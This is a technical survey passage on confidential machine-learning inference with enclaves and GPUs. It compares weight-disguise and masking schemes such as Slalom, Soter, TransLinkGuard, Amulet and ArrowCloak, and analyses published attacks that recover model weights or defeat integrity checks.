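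In general, m independent input-output pairs determine the weights of a layer with m inputs. If the inputs are the rows of a matrix X and the outputs are the rows of Y, then W = X⁻¹Y. A language model produces one such pair per token in every layer. For the Llama layer with 14,336 inputs, a text of about that many tokens could be enough, and the host would not need W′. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amulet* that hiding only the linear layer's output does not solve the problem, because a host that sees the result of the next non-linear operation can often recover that output.

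A host that has W′ needs far fewer pairs. With scales of 3 and 5 and the columns swapped, the example's disguised matrix is W′ = [[10, 3], [20, 9]]. It turns the same two inputs into (170, 69) and (10, 3). Both times, the first disguised entry is five times the second true entry, and the second disguised entry is three times the first true one. The host can therefore work out the scales and the order from two inputs, and two would usually be enough for a layer with thousands of columns. If the disguise only reorders the columns, one input is enough, as long as no two entries of the true output are equal.

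The host learns nothing new about W from a plain input alone, because it already has W′ and can multiply any vector by it. However, it could learn about W if it also saw the true output. After the non-linear operation, each layer's output becomes the next layer's input, so the enclave has to mask the inputs of every layer after the first. If the user's input is also secret, the enclave has to mask the first layer's input too.

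### The combined protocol

For each linear layer, the enclave can combine the disguise with Slalom's masks and checks as follows:

1. In the offline phase, the enclave chooses D and Π, computes W′ = WDΠ and gives W′ to the GPU.
2. Still offline, it draws a secret vector s and a mask r. It computes W′ times s for the check, and the correction term rW′.
3. When the layer's input x is ready, the enclave sends x + r.
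4. The GPU returns y, which should equal (x + r)W′.
5. The enclave accepts y only if y·s = (x + r)·(W′s).
6. It subtracts rW′, which leaves xW′.
7. It undoes Π by moving the entries back, and undoes D by dividing each entry by its scale. The result is xW.

Here is the last part of the running example, modulo 101, with r = (50, 70) and s = (7, 9) as before:

- Offline, the enclave computes W′s = (97, 221), which is (97, 19), and rW′ = (1900, 780), which is (82, 73).
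- The enclave sends x + r = (55, 76), and the GPU returns (2070, 849), which is (50, 41).
- For the check, 50·7 + 41·9 = 719 and 55·97 + 76·19 = 6,779. Both are 12 modulo 101, so the enclave accepts.
- Subtracting the correction term gives (50 − 82, 41 − 73) = (−32, −32), which is (69, 69).
- The enclave swaps the two entries, which happen to be equal. It then divides them by 3 and 5, which modulo 101 means multiplying by 34 and 81. The result is (23, 34), the correct output.

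Undoing the disguise takes little work. For the Llama layer with 4,096 outputs, it adds 4,096 multiplications to the 18,432 that one check takes.

With fresh masks in a finite field, the host sees only W′ and a series of uniformly random vectors. The traffic between the enclave and the GPU therefore reveals nothing about the weights beyond what W′ does, but masks cannot make up for a W′ that hides the weights poorly. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* broke ArrowCloak, a 2025 scheme that adds multiples of one secret vector to the scaled columns, by recovering working models from only the disguised weights and a public model.

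### What happens to the check when the weights change?

Freivalds' check works on W′ because its proof depends only on the error in the GPU's answer. The matrix could hold real weights, disguised weights or random numbers. The enclave only needs to have computed the product W′s with the same matrix that the GPU is supposed to use.

The check therefore does not show that W′ is a correct disguise of W. If someone other than the enclave prepared W′, the enclave has to test this separately, which it can do with another Freivalds check that tests whether W′s equals W times the vector DΠs.

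If the owner updates the model, the enclave has to compute a new W′, a new W′s and a new correction term for every unused mask. Each correction term takes a full matrix product, so an update takes a lot of computation when many masks are stored.

Changing only the scales and the order takes less computation, because rW′ is rW with the same disguise applied. In the example, rW was (58, 77). Multiplying its entries by 3 and 5 gives (174, 385), which reduces to (73, 82) modulo 101, and swapping them gives (82, 73), the correction term used above. An enclave that stores rW can compute rW′ this way for any new D and Π. It can also keep the old value of W′s by choosing the new s so that DΠs stays the same. But it still has to build the new W′ and copy it to the GPU, and a host that kept the old copy can compare two disguises of the same weights.

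### The check also protects the disguise

False answers can reveal the secret in the enclave, so the integrity check is useful even if the model's owner doesn't care whether customers tamper with answers on their own devices.

Suppose the layer in the example is the model's last, so the device's owner sees its output. The host returns (51, 41) instead of (50, 41). An enclave without a check subtracts the correction term to get (70, 69), swaps the entries and divides, which gives (23, 14) instead of (23, 34). Adding 1 to the first entry changed the second output by −20, which is 1/5 modulo 101. The owner now knows that the first column of W′ is the second column of W multiplied by five. If the enclave runs the check, the check's left side is 19 instead of 12, so the enclave rejects the answer and reveals nothing more.

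Published attacks also use false results. Saini and colleagues broke a version of TransLinkGuard that reuses stored masks. In their attack, the host first passes chosen values to the enclave in place of real results.

### One secret number, or one for each filter

Existing designs mostly use stronger disguises than WDΠ but leave out the check, the masks or both. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker disguise. It multiplies all the weights of an operation by a single secret number, and the enclave divides the result by that number. Replacing negative numbers with zero still works on values scaled by a positive number, so the GPU can sometimes run several operations before the enclave has to undo the scaling. The enclave runs a randomly chosen share of the operations itself.

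Shen and colleagues noticed that an observer could sometimes work out the secret number from the values entering and leaving the enclave, so Soter scales those values too. Scaling hides much less than adding a mask, because it preserves proportions and leaves zeros unchanged. If the enclave multiplies (5, 6) by 3, for example, the host sees (15, 18), which has the same ratio. The host can also see the exact ratio between any two weights in an operation, so Soter falls short of its stated goal that the host should learn nothing significant about the weights.

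Soter cut latency by up to 72.6% compared with running the whole model in the enclave. It took up to 1.2 times as long as systems that divide a model between the enclave and the GPU without checking the results. Its hidden test inputs caught tampering within ten tests with 99.9% probability. Saini and colleagues later bypassed these tests, because Soter builds all the test inputs from a fixed basis.

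In *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), the enclave multiplies each filter of a convolution by its own secret scale and adds a random filter to it. The GPU also receives the random filters, mixed among the disguised ones in a secret order. A layer with 64 filters might become one with 76, of which 12 are random. After the GPU has run all 76, the enclave subtracts from each disguised filter's result the result of the random filter added to it, then divides by the scale.

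ShadowNet also masks the input of every layer after the first, with a fresh mask for each image and correction terms computed offline. Sun and colleagues draw these masks from a range of real numbers, so they hide values imperfectly, whereas masks in a finite field hide them perfectly. Under their security theorem, the host cannot tell which of a set of possible filters is the real one. This holds only if every candidate is equally likely at the start, but an attacker who has the public model that the company started from knows that some are far more likely than others.

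Sun and colleagues tested ShadowNet on a development board with a smartphone processor and ARM TrustZone. The table gives the extra time per image when the linear layers ran on the ordinary part of the CPU.

| Network | Extra time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 284 ms | 183% |
| ResNet-44 | 51 ms | 221% |
| MiniVGG | 48 ms | 178% |
| AlexNet | 137 ms | 61% |

Much of the delay comes from loading new masks into the enclave, which took about 200 of the 284 milliseconds for MobileNet. MobileNet needs 37 MB of mask data and other small parameters, more than twice the size of its original weights. AlexNet slowed down least because it needs only 5 MB of such data, despite having 242 MB of weights.

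Moving ShadowNet's linear layers to the board's GPU saved only 9 to 13% of the time in three of the networks and made ResNet-44 12% slower. The GPU was only about twice as fast as the CPU, and ResNet-44 switches in and out of the enclave 44 times per image. Disguising the weights so that the GPU can do the work brings little benefit on a device like this, although a faster GPU would save more time.

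### Keeping part of the weights back

Instead of scaling the weights, *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) subtracts a secret combination of random filters from each real filter. The GPU receives the resulting filters, along with the random filters and some decoys, and the enclave shuffles both the filters and their input channels. During inference, the enclave adds the missing combination back to the GPU's results. It computes this combination once per layer, because all the filters share it.

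Zheng and colleagues' algorithm subtracts the same combination from every filter. This saves time but weakens the disguise, because the difference between two disguised filters equals the difference between the originals, apart from the order of the channels. Zheng and colleagues also describe the masks inconsistently. The offline algorithm prepares a correction for one global mask, but the online algorithm draws new noise for each input. Reusing the global mask for several inputs would be insecure.

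On AlexNet, MirageNet processed about 71% as many images per second as Zheng and colleagues' basic pipeline with an enclave and a GPU. GroupCover, an earlier scheme that mixes filters together, reached 56%. The networks' accuracy did not change. In the security test, an attacker who used the disguised weights did 0.56 times as well as one who could only query the model. This suggests the attack was weak, since an attacker could do better by ignoring the weights. It does not show that a disguised model is harder to copy than one that is entirely hidden.

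*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) divides each weight matrix W into two matrices that add up to W. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components, each a column multiplied by a row. The trusted side keeps the most valuable components and the untrusted side gets the rest. If the trusted side kept 50 components of the Llama layer, for example, it would do 50 × 18,432 = 921,600 multiplications per input, or 1.6% of the full product. The trusted side adds a mask to intermediate results before sending them out, and later subtracts a precomputed correction term.

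The security of SLIP depends on whether the exposed part of the model is useless to a thief. Refael and colleagues define a division as safe if the exposed part helps a thief no more than queries to the model would, and they hypothesize that language models can be divided safely. In their experiments, retraining the exposed part restored only some of the model's performance, and it restored less when less of the model was exposed.

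They aim for the trusted side to do only a small share of the computation, such as a tenth, and report a minimal effect on latency. However, their trusted side can be a cloud server instead of an enclave on the device. With one round trip per layer and 20 milliseconds per trip, a 32-layer model would spend 0.64 seconds per token waiting for the network. An enclave beside the GPU would avoid most of that delay.

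### Fewer trips to the enclave

ShadowNet, MirageNet and SLIP return computation to the trusted side after each protected layer. Other designs use disguises that let the GPU run more of the network before computation returns there.

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives every transformer layer its own secret order for the numbers that pass through it, and rearranges the rows of the layer's weight matrices to match. If the input arrives in the right order, the two rearrangements cancel, so the queries, keys and values come out as normal and the GPU can compute attention without the enclave. The enclave only has to change the order between layers.

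It does this around the last large matrix in each layer. The GPU sends the enclave the values to be multiplied by this matrix, and the enclave adds a mask, shuffles them and sends them back. The GPU multiplies them by the rearranged matrix. The enclave then subtracts the correction term and puts the result in the next layer's order. The shuffle also protects the mask. The GPU has already seen the unmasked values, so without the shuffle it could find the mask by subtraction.

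Li and colleagues calculate that the enclave does less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic, and only 0.0115% for LLaMA2-7B. They estimate about 20% for Soter and 27% for ShadowNet. But they did not measure running times or count the correction terms, which either the enclave or the model's provider has to compute offline. In LLaMA-3 8B, the masked matrix accounts for a quarter of all the multiplications by weights, so an enclave that prepares fresh masks for TransLinkGuard by itself would still do about a quarter of the model's linear work.

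Li and colleagues tested security by letting attackers retrain the rearranged model with less than 1% of the original training data. On average, the resulting copies were 1.01 times as accurate as copies made without the weights, compared with 2.5 times when the model was unprotected. A better-informed attacker retrained only the parts around the secret shuffle. With LLaMA2-7B, this attacker's copy scored 5.3% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 42.7% for the original model and 1.0% for a copy made without the weights.

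These results show that retraining is a poor way to undo the shuffle, but an attacker may still be able to work out the order directly. The first layer also uses the ordinary order so that the model can accept normal input, which leaves most of that layer's matrices undisguised.

Amulet needs only two exchanges with the enclave for a whole inference, one at the start and one at the end. Mao and colleagues multiply the input X on both sides by secret random matrices, P and Q₀, and disguise the first layer's weights as Q₀⁻¹WQ₁. When the GPU multiplies the two, Q₀ cancels:

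(PXQ₀)(Q₀⁻¹WQ₁) = P(XW)Q₁

The result is already in the form the next layer needs, because that layer's disguised weights begin with Q₁⁻¹. The enclave also subtracts a one-time mask from the input, so that a user cannot learn about the matrices by choosing special inputs.

Non-linear operations are harder because the mixing combines positive and negative numbers before the GPU can replace the negative ones with zero. Amulet gives the GPU additional matrices that turn the mixing into a shuffle, in which each value becomes a block of copies multiplied by positive random numbers. The GPU applies the operation to these blocks and then uses more matrices to restore the mixing. A step that was a simple comparison now takes four matrix multiplications.

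Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with SGX and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super. Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the GPU, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the enclave and about 2.2 times faster than TSQP, an earlier obfuscation system. The extra matrices increased the stored size of the 152-layer ResNet from 223 to 677 MB. Some of these matrices must be new for each inference. Preparing them took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model, which Mao and colleagues count as offline work.

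They also claim to prove that the disguised weights contain no information about the originals, but this cannot be true. Doubling every weight in W doubles every disguised weight, so the sizes of the disguised weights reveal something about the sizes of the originals. The proof also does not cover attention, where the secret matrices cancel in the product of queries and keys. This exposes the true attention scores to the GPU, with only the order of the tokens shuffled, and those scores depend on the weights.

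*SLIM*, which Wang, Guan and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also lets disguised values pass through several layers before returning to the enclave. It mixes the weights with Householder matrices, which reflect a vector as if in a mirror, and shuffles them between reflections. A reflection changes every entry of a 4,096-number vector with about 8,200 multiplications, while multiplying by an arbitrary matrix would take 16.8 million. SLIM divides the vector into blocks and reflects each one separately, so it needs the shuffles to spread the mixing across blocks. Wang and colleagues report speedups of up to 13.8 times over earlier obfuscation schemes, but that comparison does not show how much slower SLIM is than an unprotected GPU.

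### Which guarantees do these designs offer?

The table compares the designs with Slalom and with the combined protocol. The last column lists the method each one uses to disguise the weights, which may or may not work.

| Design | Integrity | Input privacy | Model confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | Freivalds' check | Masks at every layer | None |
| Soter | Hidden test inputs, since broken | None | One secret number per operation |
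| ShadowNet | None | None | Scaled filters with random ones added, in secret order |
| MirageNet | None | Masks the input, but privacy is not a goal | Incomplete filters and decoys, in secret order |
| SLIP | None | None | Most valuable components withheld |
| TransLinkGuard | None | None | Secret order for each layer |
| Amulet | None | Not a goal | Random mixing on both sides |
| SLIM | Not a stated goal | Not a stated goal | Reflections and shuffles |
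| Combined protocol | Freivalds' check | Masks at every layer | Scaled columns in secret order |

Zheng and colleagues list "integrity" among MirageNet's goals, but they mean only that the enclave recovers the same answer as the original model when the GPU is honest. Refael and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody tampers with SLIP's messages.

Freivalds' check would be easiest to add to ShadowNet, MirageNet and SLIP, because their enclave or trusted server already receives the result of each outsourced product. Sun and colleagues leave integrity to Slalom's method for this reason. To use the check, the three systems would have to move from floating point to a finite field or accept a tolerance for rounding.

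The check is less suited to designs that send little data back to the enclave. In TransLinkGuard, only one matrix product per layer returns to the enclave in a form it could check, while the queries, keys, values and attention stay on the GPU. Amulet's enclave could check the linear layers after the run, since their disguised weights are fixed, but it would have to read every layer's input and output. That would restore much of the traffic that Amulet removes. The non-linear steps would need a different test, because their matrices change with each inference.

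ShadowNet, SLIP and TransLinkGuard give the GPU the model's input without a mask, as Soter does. This is harmless on a customer's own device. Amulet hides the input from the GPU, but the input first passes through ordinary memory, where the host can read it.

The difference matters when one of these designs runs in the cloud. Shen and colleagues suggest using Soter there when a model's provider does not trust the server owner. The server owner would then see users' queries, because Soter protects only the provider's secret.

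## Can the enclave save work by reusing stored masks and test inputs?

The combined protocol needs a new mask and a new correction term for every input to every layer, and each correction term takes as many multiplications as the layer itself. A designer can avoid most of this work by storing a few random vectors (a fixed basis) with their products and combining them into new masks as needed. The enclave can make hidden test inputs in the same way, as Soter and TSQP do. In February 2026, Saini and colleagues showed that using a fixed basis defeats the purpose of both the masks and the tests.

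### What a fixed basis saves

In the offline phase, the enclave draws K random vectors n₁, …, n_K and multiplies each by W. For every new input it draws K random coefficients c₁, …, c_K and uses

r = c₁n₁ + … + c_K n_K

as the mask. Because the layer is linear, the correction term is the same combination of the stored products:

rW = c₁(n₁W) + … + c_K(n_K W)

The enclave never has to multiply by W again. Saini and colleagues measured the savings on LLaMA-3 8B protected by TransLinkGuard, in which the enclave masks the input to one large matrix per layer. Each matrix has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and they set K to 10.

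| | Fresh masks, computed on demand | Fixed basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for one layer | about 224 MB | about 0.7 MB |
| Time for one correction term | over 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Time to the first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Tokens per second, eight requests at once | 0.5 | 18.6 |

The enclave code ran on a single thread. Even if the work were spread perfectly over the server's 16 cores, the first token would take about 12 seconds with fresh masks. For the larger LLaMA-3.1, with 405 billion parameters, one correction term takes close to a second. The model has 126 layers, so the total is about two minutes per token. Saini and colleagues give a total of up to 32 seconds, but they count only 32 layers.

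Instead of computing fresh masks on demand, the enclave can securely prepare them offline, as in the original TransLinkGuard. At the speeds in the table, this takes about 2.2 seconds per token, so eight idle hours would yield masks for about 13,000 tokens. The correction terms would fill 6.7 GB. A fixed basis is tempting because it avoids both the preparation and the storage. Saini and colleagues describe designers who adopt it as "forced" to do so, which is too strong because they could prepare masks offline instead.

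### Ten stored answers

Hidden test inputs catch cheating only if the host cannot tell them from real data, so Shen and colleagues saw that the tests have to keep changing. A host that watches the traffic would soon recognise a fixed set, answer it correctly and falsify everything else. Working out the answer to each new test from scratch would take the enclave too long, since a CPU can be 30 times slower than a GPU at linear operations. Soter therefore stores ten random inputs and their answers for each operation it gives to the GPU. To make a new test, the enclave picks some of the ten at random, multiplies each by a random coefficient and adds them up.

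In the running example, with W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], the enclave might have stored the input (1, 0) with the answer (1, 2), and the input (2, 1) with the answer (5, 8). Three times the first input plus twice the second gives a new test input, (7, 2). The same combination of the answers gives (13, 22), which is the product of (7, 2) and W.

Soter sends a test alongside the real values every time data passes from the enclave to the GPU. It also keeps the network's first two operations in the enclave, because the device's owner knows the network's input and could otherwise recognise the real values immediately. In six networks, the tests took about 10 to 12% of the total running time.

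The rule for combining answers fails when the operation replaces negative numbers with zero, although Shen and colleagues state that it holds there too. That operation turns −3 into 0 and 5 into 5, so the combined answer would be 5, but applying it to the sum of −3 and 5 gives 2. The tests are therefore reliable only for linear operations. Soter produced no false alarms in its evaluation, so the software presumably tested only linear operations.

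Soter's 99.9% chance of catching tampering within ten tests matches an experiment in which Shen and colleagues made 10,000 random changes to the weights on the GPU, all of which Soter eventually caught. Simple guessing would also give this figure. If a host sees one real vector and one test and alters one of them at random, it escapes detection half the time, and it escapes ten times in a row about once in 1,024. On that reading, a host that tampers only once has an even chance of success, compared with one in a trillion in Slalom.

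The tests don't save computation over Freivalds' check either. For the Llama layer, combining ten stored inputs and answers takes 184,320 multiplications, compared with 18,432 for one precomputed Freivalds check, and the GPU must also compute an extra product.

Shen and colleagues argued that a host could not recognise the tests because the distances between randomly sampled test inputs followed the same bell-shaped distribution as those for ordinary queries. But these distances don't show whether the test inputs all lie in the same few directions.

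### Why a few stored vectors hide so little

Masks from a fixed basis leak because they hide an input only in the directions that the stored vectors span. The masks in Carnival, which Bruhns and colleagues build from public vectors, leak for the same reason. Suppose each input has three entries and the basis is the single vector (1, 2, 4), so all the masks lie on one line. If the enclave adds the mask (10, 20, 40) to the input (5, 6, 7), the host sees (15, 26, 47). The second entry minus twice the first is −4 in both the input and the message, and the third minus four times the first is −13 in both. A host that knows the line therefore learns two independent facts about the input from every message.

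The GPU can also use the line to recognize the tests, because any test built from this basis has entries in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and real data rarely does. Modulo 101, a random vector falls on the line about once in 10,000 times.

With K stored vectors, the line becomes a K-dimensional subspace, such as a plane for two vectors. For the Llama layer with K = 10, the masks cover 10 of 14,336 directions and leave 14,326 exposed. Using new coefficients for every mask does not help, because all the masks still lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace, and any ten independent samples determine it. Saini and colleagues worked modulo a 31-bit prime, so ten coefficients allow about 2³¹⁰ masks, far too many to guess. With that prime, however, ten random samples are enough to determine the subspace in all but about one in 2 billion cases.

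The enclave cannot get more than K safe masks by combining K stored vectors, and it could get that many by using each vector once. If the stored vectors are uniformly random, the first K masks made from them are almost always as good as K fresh ones. After that, every new mask is a linear combination of earlier masks.

A fixed basis saves the enclave work because the masks and their correction terms are linear combinations of stored vectors, but linear relations are also easy for the host to solve. Slalom's enclave also reuses a secret, since it generates all its masks from one AES key, but the cipher's output is not a linear function of the key. Seeing some masks therefore doesn't help anyone predict the rest, but the enclave also can't use the key to compute the correction term with less work. In Carnival, the host knows the subspace from the start, whereas with secret vectors it has to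 learn the subspace first.

### What the attacks achieved

Saini and colleagues tried both uses of a fixed basis. In the attack on model confidentiality, the adversary wants the secret orders in which a system like TransLinkGuard has shuffled its weights. Once the adversary knows the subspace that the basis spans, the masks no longer hide how the enclave rearranges the values it receives, and the adversary can use that rearrangement to recover the weights.

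In the attack on integrity, the host at first only observes the inputs. The real data change from run to run, but the tests always come from the same subspace, so the host can eventually identify it. The host can then answer the tests correctly and falsify the real results.

Both attacks failed when the adversary had too few samples to determine the whole subspace, and succeeded every time once it had K samples (two sets of K in the attack on integrity). Keeping K secret would not help, because the adversary can work it out from the samples. In the TransLinkGuard-like system, the number of independent directions among the masks stops growing once it reaches K.

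The table gives the time to recover the secret order protecting the masked matrix in one layer. The last column multiplies this time by the number of layers in each model. The result is only a rough estimate, partly because each layer also has a second, shorter secret order.

| Model | Entries in each masked vector | One layer | All layers, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 minutes | 3.3 hours |
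| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 minutes | 15 hours |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 minutes | 34 hours |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 minutes | 9 days |

These times come from single-threaded code, so a determined attacker could be faster. Nine days is a short time to copy a model that cost millions of dollars to train. The copy is also exact. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B solved 82.34% of a set of mathematics problems, the same share as the original. It produced 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected system, because it no longer needed the enclave. Unlike many attacks on disguised weights, this one doesn't need a public model that resembles the secret one.

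Saini and colleagues also tested two obvious countermeasures. One was to build each mask or test from a random subset of the stored vectors, as Soter already does. These combinations still lie in the same subspace, so the attacks needed more samples but again succeeded 100% of the time.

The other countermeasure was to increase K. The success rate stayed at 100%, and the time needed to attack TransLinkGuard's masks grew only in proportion to K. Memory also limits K. An enclave with 128 MB could store at most 56 vectors per layer for LLaMA-3 8B, even if it stored nothing else.

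A server enclave can store far more vectors, but each one adds 18,432 multiplications to the work of making a mask and its correction term. With about 3,200 vectors, this comes to 58.7 million multiplications, as many as computing the correction term directly. A basis small enough to save any arithmetic therefore leaves at least 11,000 of the 14,336 directions uncovered.

### Which systems are broken?

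The integrity result applies to Soter as its designers described it, because Soter stores ten inputs by default. The confidentiality result applies to a modified TransLinkGuard that builds its masks from a fixed basis. The original design by Li and colleagues uses a new mask for each inference and no fixed basis. Saini and colleagues call their target a "TLG-like system" and argue that the original would need a fixed basis to run large models at a useful speed. They have shown that a fixed basis would break confidentiality, but not that their attack works against TransLinkGuard with one-time masks.

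The confidentiality attack also requires the adversary to choose the values that the enclave masks, more than 14,000 times for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B. An adversary who controls the host can do this in TransLinkGuard because the enclave accepts those values from the GPU. Adding Freivalds' check to the masked product would not prevent the attack, because the host supplies the false values before masking, and the GPU can then multiply the masked vector correctly and pass the check. To stop the attack, the enclave would have to verify the steps that produced the values, including attention.

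An enclave could instead look for suspicious inputs or limit the number of requests. Saini and colleagues did not test these defences, but expect them to slow the attack without removing the flaw. A limit low enough to stop the attack would also interfere with ordinary use, since a few long documents contain 14,000 tokens. The integrity attack is even harder to detect, because the host does nothing unusual while it learns the subspace.

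Saini and colleagues ran both attacks in simulation, against their own versions of the core protocols rather than Soter's published software. They measured the speed of masking on real SGX hardware. They did not attack TSQP separately, so their claim about it depends on TSQP using the same kind of tests.

For the integrity attack, they also drew the non-test data from a normal distribution. Intermediate results in an actual network are less varied, and some patterns recur for almost every input. A host might therefore mistake a recurring pattern in the data for part of the test subspace. This would probably do the host little harm, because the subspace it had learned would still contain all the tests. At worst, it would leave some non-test results unaltered because it mistook them for tests.

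A bigger difference may be that Soter uses floating point, while the simulations used exact arithmetic modulo a prime. With rounding errors, a host can learn the subspace only approximately. The errors should be tiny compared with the distance between a typical real vector and a ten-dimensional subspace, so they are unlikely to stop the host from recognizing the tests, but the simulations don't establish this. Soter also scales the values it sends, which doesn't help because multiplying a vector by a number leaves it in the same subspace.

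### Why Freivalds' secret can be reused

Slalom's enclave also uses its secret vector s many times, but it avoids this flaw because the host never receives s, Ws or any vector made from them. The host learns only whether its answer passed, whereas a mask from a fixed basis gives it thousands of numbers that depend linearly on the stored secrets.

Saini and colleagues conclude that any secret material reused across queries is a potential liability. This is a sensible warning, but a rule against all such reuse would also exclude Slalom's AES key. A more useful rule is to ask what the host could work out from everything it receives while the secret is in use. With s, the host could work out very little, as long as the enclave replaces s after a failed check.

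Soter could therefore fix its integrity check by replacing the hidden tests with Freivalds' check. Soter disguises an operation's weights by multiplying them all by one number, so when the enclave changes that number, it can rescale Ws to match. But the enclave would have to allow for rounding errors. It would also need the input and output of every linear operation, including those in the middle of a series that the GPU currently runs without interruption.

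### Replies and repairs

As of December 2026, the teams behind Soter, TSQP and TransLinkGuard do not appear to have published a reply. *DistShield* (Song, Xiong and Sun, 2026), a later paper by a group that includes two of TSQP's designers, addresses a different problem. It reports that existing schemes leave disguised weights in unusual clusters, which make the protected weights easier to pick out. The remedy changes the distribution of the disguised weights and does not affect tests built from a fixed basis.

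Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could send the device batches of single-use masks with their correction terms. This removes the flaw but makes the device depend on a network connection. For a TransLinkGuard version of LLaMA-3 8B, the correction terms take about 0.5 MB per token, so a 500-token reply would need about 260 MB. The server would also have to do about a quarter of the model's multiplications by weights for each token, which removes much of the reason for running the model on the device.

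A better fix might keep the stored material but change how the enclave combines it. Merbaum and colleagues make each mask by combining a small, secret selection of vectors from a list that spans the whole space, so the masks are not confined to a small subspace.

The list needs about three times as many vectors as the input has entries, so it takes much more memory than a fixed basis. For the Llama layer, three times 14,336 vectors with 4,096 products each would take about 700 MB, compared with 0.7 MB for the basis of ten. All 32 layers would take 22.5 GB. The enclave also couldn't simply leave the products in ordinary memory, because the host could see which ones the enclave read. Once the host knew the selection, the mask would again lie in a small known subspace.

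Merbaum and colleagues assume that the weights are public, so they don't need to hide the products. If the model is secret, the products must be secret too, because anyone who knows enough vectors and their products can solve for W. The enclave would then need to hold or encrypt all 22.5 GB. A server enclave with a large protected memory could do that, but ARM TrustZone on a phone typically has only 16 to 64 MB.

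MOSAIC hides the model as well as the input. According to Merbaum and colleagues, it relies on two cryptographic assumptions, LPN and learning with errors, and adds noise that can make a result wrong.

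## Can disguised weights be recovered even when everything else is masked and checked?

Weights can be recovered from most of the fast disguises that researchers have attacked so far. The GPU must hold the disguised weights to multiply by them, so whoever controls the host can copy and study them. Masks hide the data that passes between the enclave and the GPU, and Freivalds' check catches wrong products. Neither stops an attacker who only reads the disguised weights W′, because the attacker doesn't need the masked data and doesn't alter any products.

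In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues broke five existing disguises in this way and proposed a stronger one, ArrowCloak, to be used with Freivalds' check and one-time pads. A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak too, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*.

### Scaling and shuffling leave directions intact

Most companies take a large public model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the public model's weights are a good estimate of the secret ones.

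Each column of a weight matrix has a length and a direction, like an arrow. Multiplying a column by a secret number changes its length, and shuffling changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. In the running example, the column (1, 3) multiplied by 5 becomes (5, 15), whose second entry is still three times the first. If the public parent has a column (1, 2.9), the match is easy to see.

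Wang and colleagues measured the closeness of these matches by cosine distance, which is 0 for two arrows that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. The average distance between a fine-tuned column and its parent was 0.0006, while the next closest column in the parent model was at 0.80. Their attack, ArrowMatch, uses this gap to find the secret order. It then estimates the scales from the columns' lengths and corrects those estimates by retraining on less than 1% of the original training data.

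The table shows the results for an image classifier, ViT, on a dataset with 100 categories. A copy made from unprotected weights reached 92.8% accuracy, and one made without any weights reached 44.1%.

| Design | Copy retrained from the disguised weights as they are | Copy made with ArrowMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Soter | 2.4% | 87.8% |
| TSQP | 2.1% | 86.8% |
| TransLinkGuard | 5.4% | 89.9% |
| Tempo | 2.8% | 89.9% |
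| ShadowNet | 1.2% | 89.5% |

Across twelve combinations of model and task, ArrowMatch's copies were on average 1.64 to 1.68 times as accurate as copies made without the weights, compared with 1.70 times for copies made from unprotected weights. The attack recovered the original positions of at least 99.98% of the columns.

Retraining the disguised weights directly, as in the middle column, is the test that had made several of these designs, including TransLinkGuard, look safe.

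Soter and TSQP did slightly better than the rest, Soter because it kept 20% of the weights in the enclave and TSQP because it trains the model to differ from its parent. TSQP cannot make the two models very different without losing accuracy. Neither method's advantage came from its secret scales.

The combined protocol also disguises the weights only by scaling and shuffling columns. Its arithmetic is modulo a prime, which scrambles the visible proportions but adds little protection, because with Slalom's prime each column has only about 17 million possible scales. Almost every wrong scale leaves large, random-looking numbers where real weights would be small.

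### ArrowCloak turns every column

ArrowCloak is meant to hide the directions as well. The enclave or the model's owner adds up secret multiples of the columns w₁, …, wₙ to get one secret vector:

v = k₁w₁ + … + kₙwₙ

Each column then gets its own secret scale pᵢ and its own secret multiple qᵢ of v:

disguised column i = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Finally, the columns go into a secret order. For an input x, the GPU's result for column i is pᵢ(x·wᵢ) + qᵢ(x·v). If the enclave calls this result yᵢ, it can recover the true output with

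x·wᵢ = (yᵢ − qᵢ(x·v)) / pᵢ

The running example, in ordinary whole numbers, has the columns (1, 3) and (2, 4). Suppose v is their sum, (3, 7). Scaling the columns by 3 and 5, then adding 2v to the first and v to the second, gives the disguised columns (9, 23) and (13, 27). For the input x = (5, 6), the GPU returns 183 and 227. The enclave computes x·v = 57 and recovers the correct output, (183 − 2·57)/3 = 23 and (227 − 57)/5 = 34. If the enclave has also masked the input, it first subtracts rW′, as in the combined protocol.

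The enclave computes x·v only once per input. For the Llama layer in the earlier examples, the whole correction takes about 22,500 multiplications and divisions, compared with 58.7 million multiplications for the layer.

Wang and colleagues timed ArrowCloak on a desktop computer with SGX and an Nvidia GTX 1080. GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, 23.3 seconds in the enclave alone, and 4.3 seconds with Slalom, which doesn't disguise the weights. Recovering the true outputs took about 41% of ArrowCloak's running time.

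Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch's copies were on average only 1.10 times as accurate as copies made without the weights. The disguised columns pointed almost as far from the columns they came from as random vectors would. But ArrowMatch relies on preserved directions, which ArrowCloak was built to remove, so this test could not show whether ArrowCloak had left some other pattern.

### What the shared vector leaves behind

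Every disguised column contains a multiple of the same vector v. This vector is the sum of hundreds of columns, so it is long and pulls all the disguised columns towards one line. Singular value decomposition, the method SLIP uses to split a matrix into simple components, shows this line as by far the largest component. Liu and colleagues estimated its direction to within 0.032 degrees in every layer they measured.

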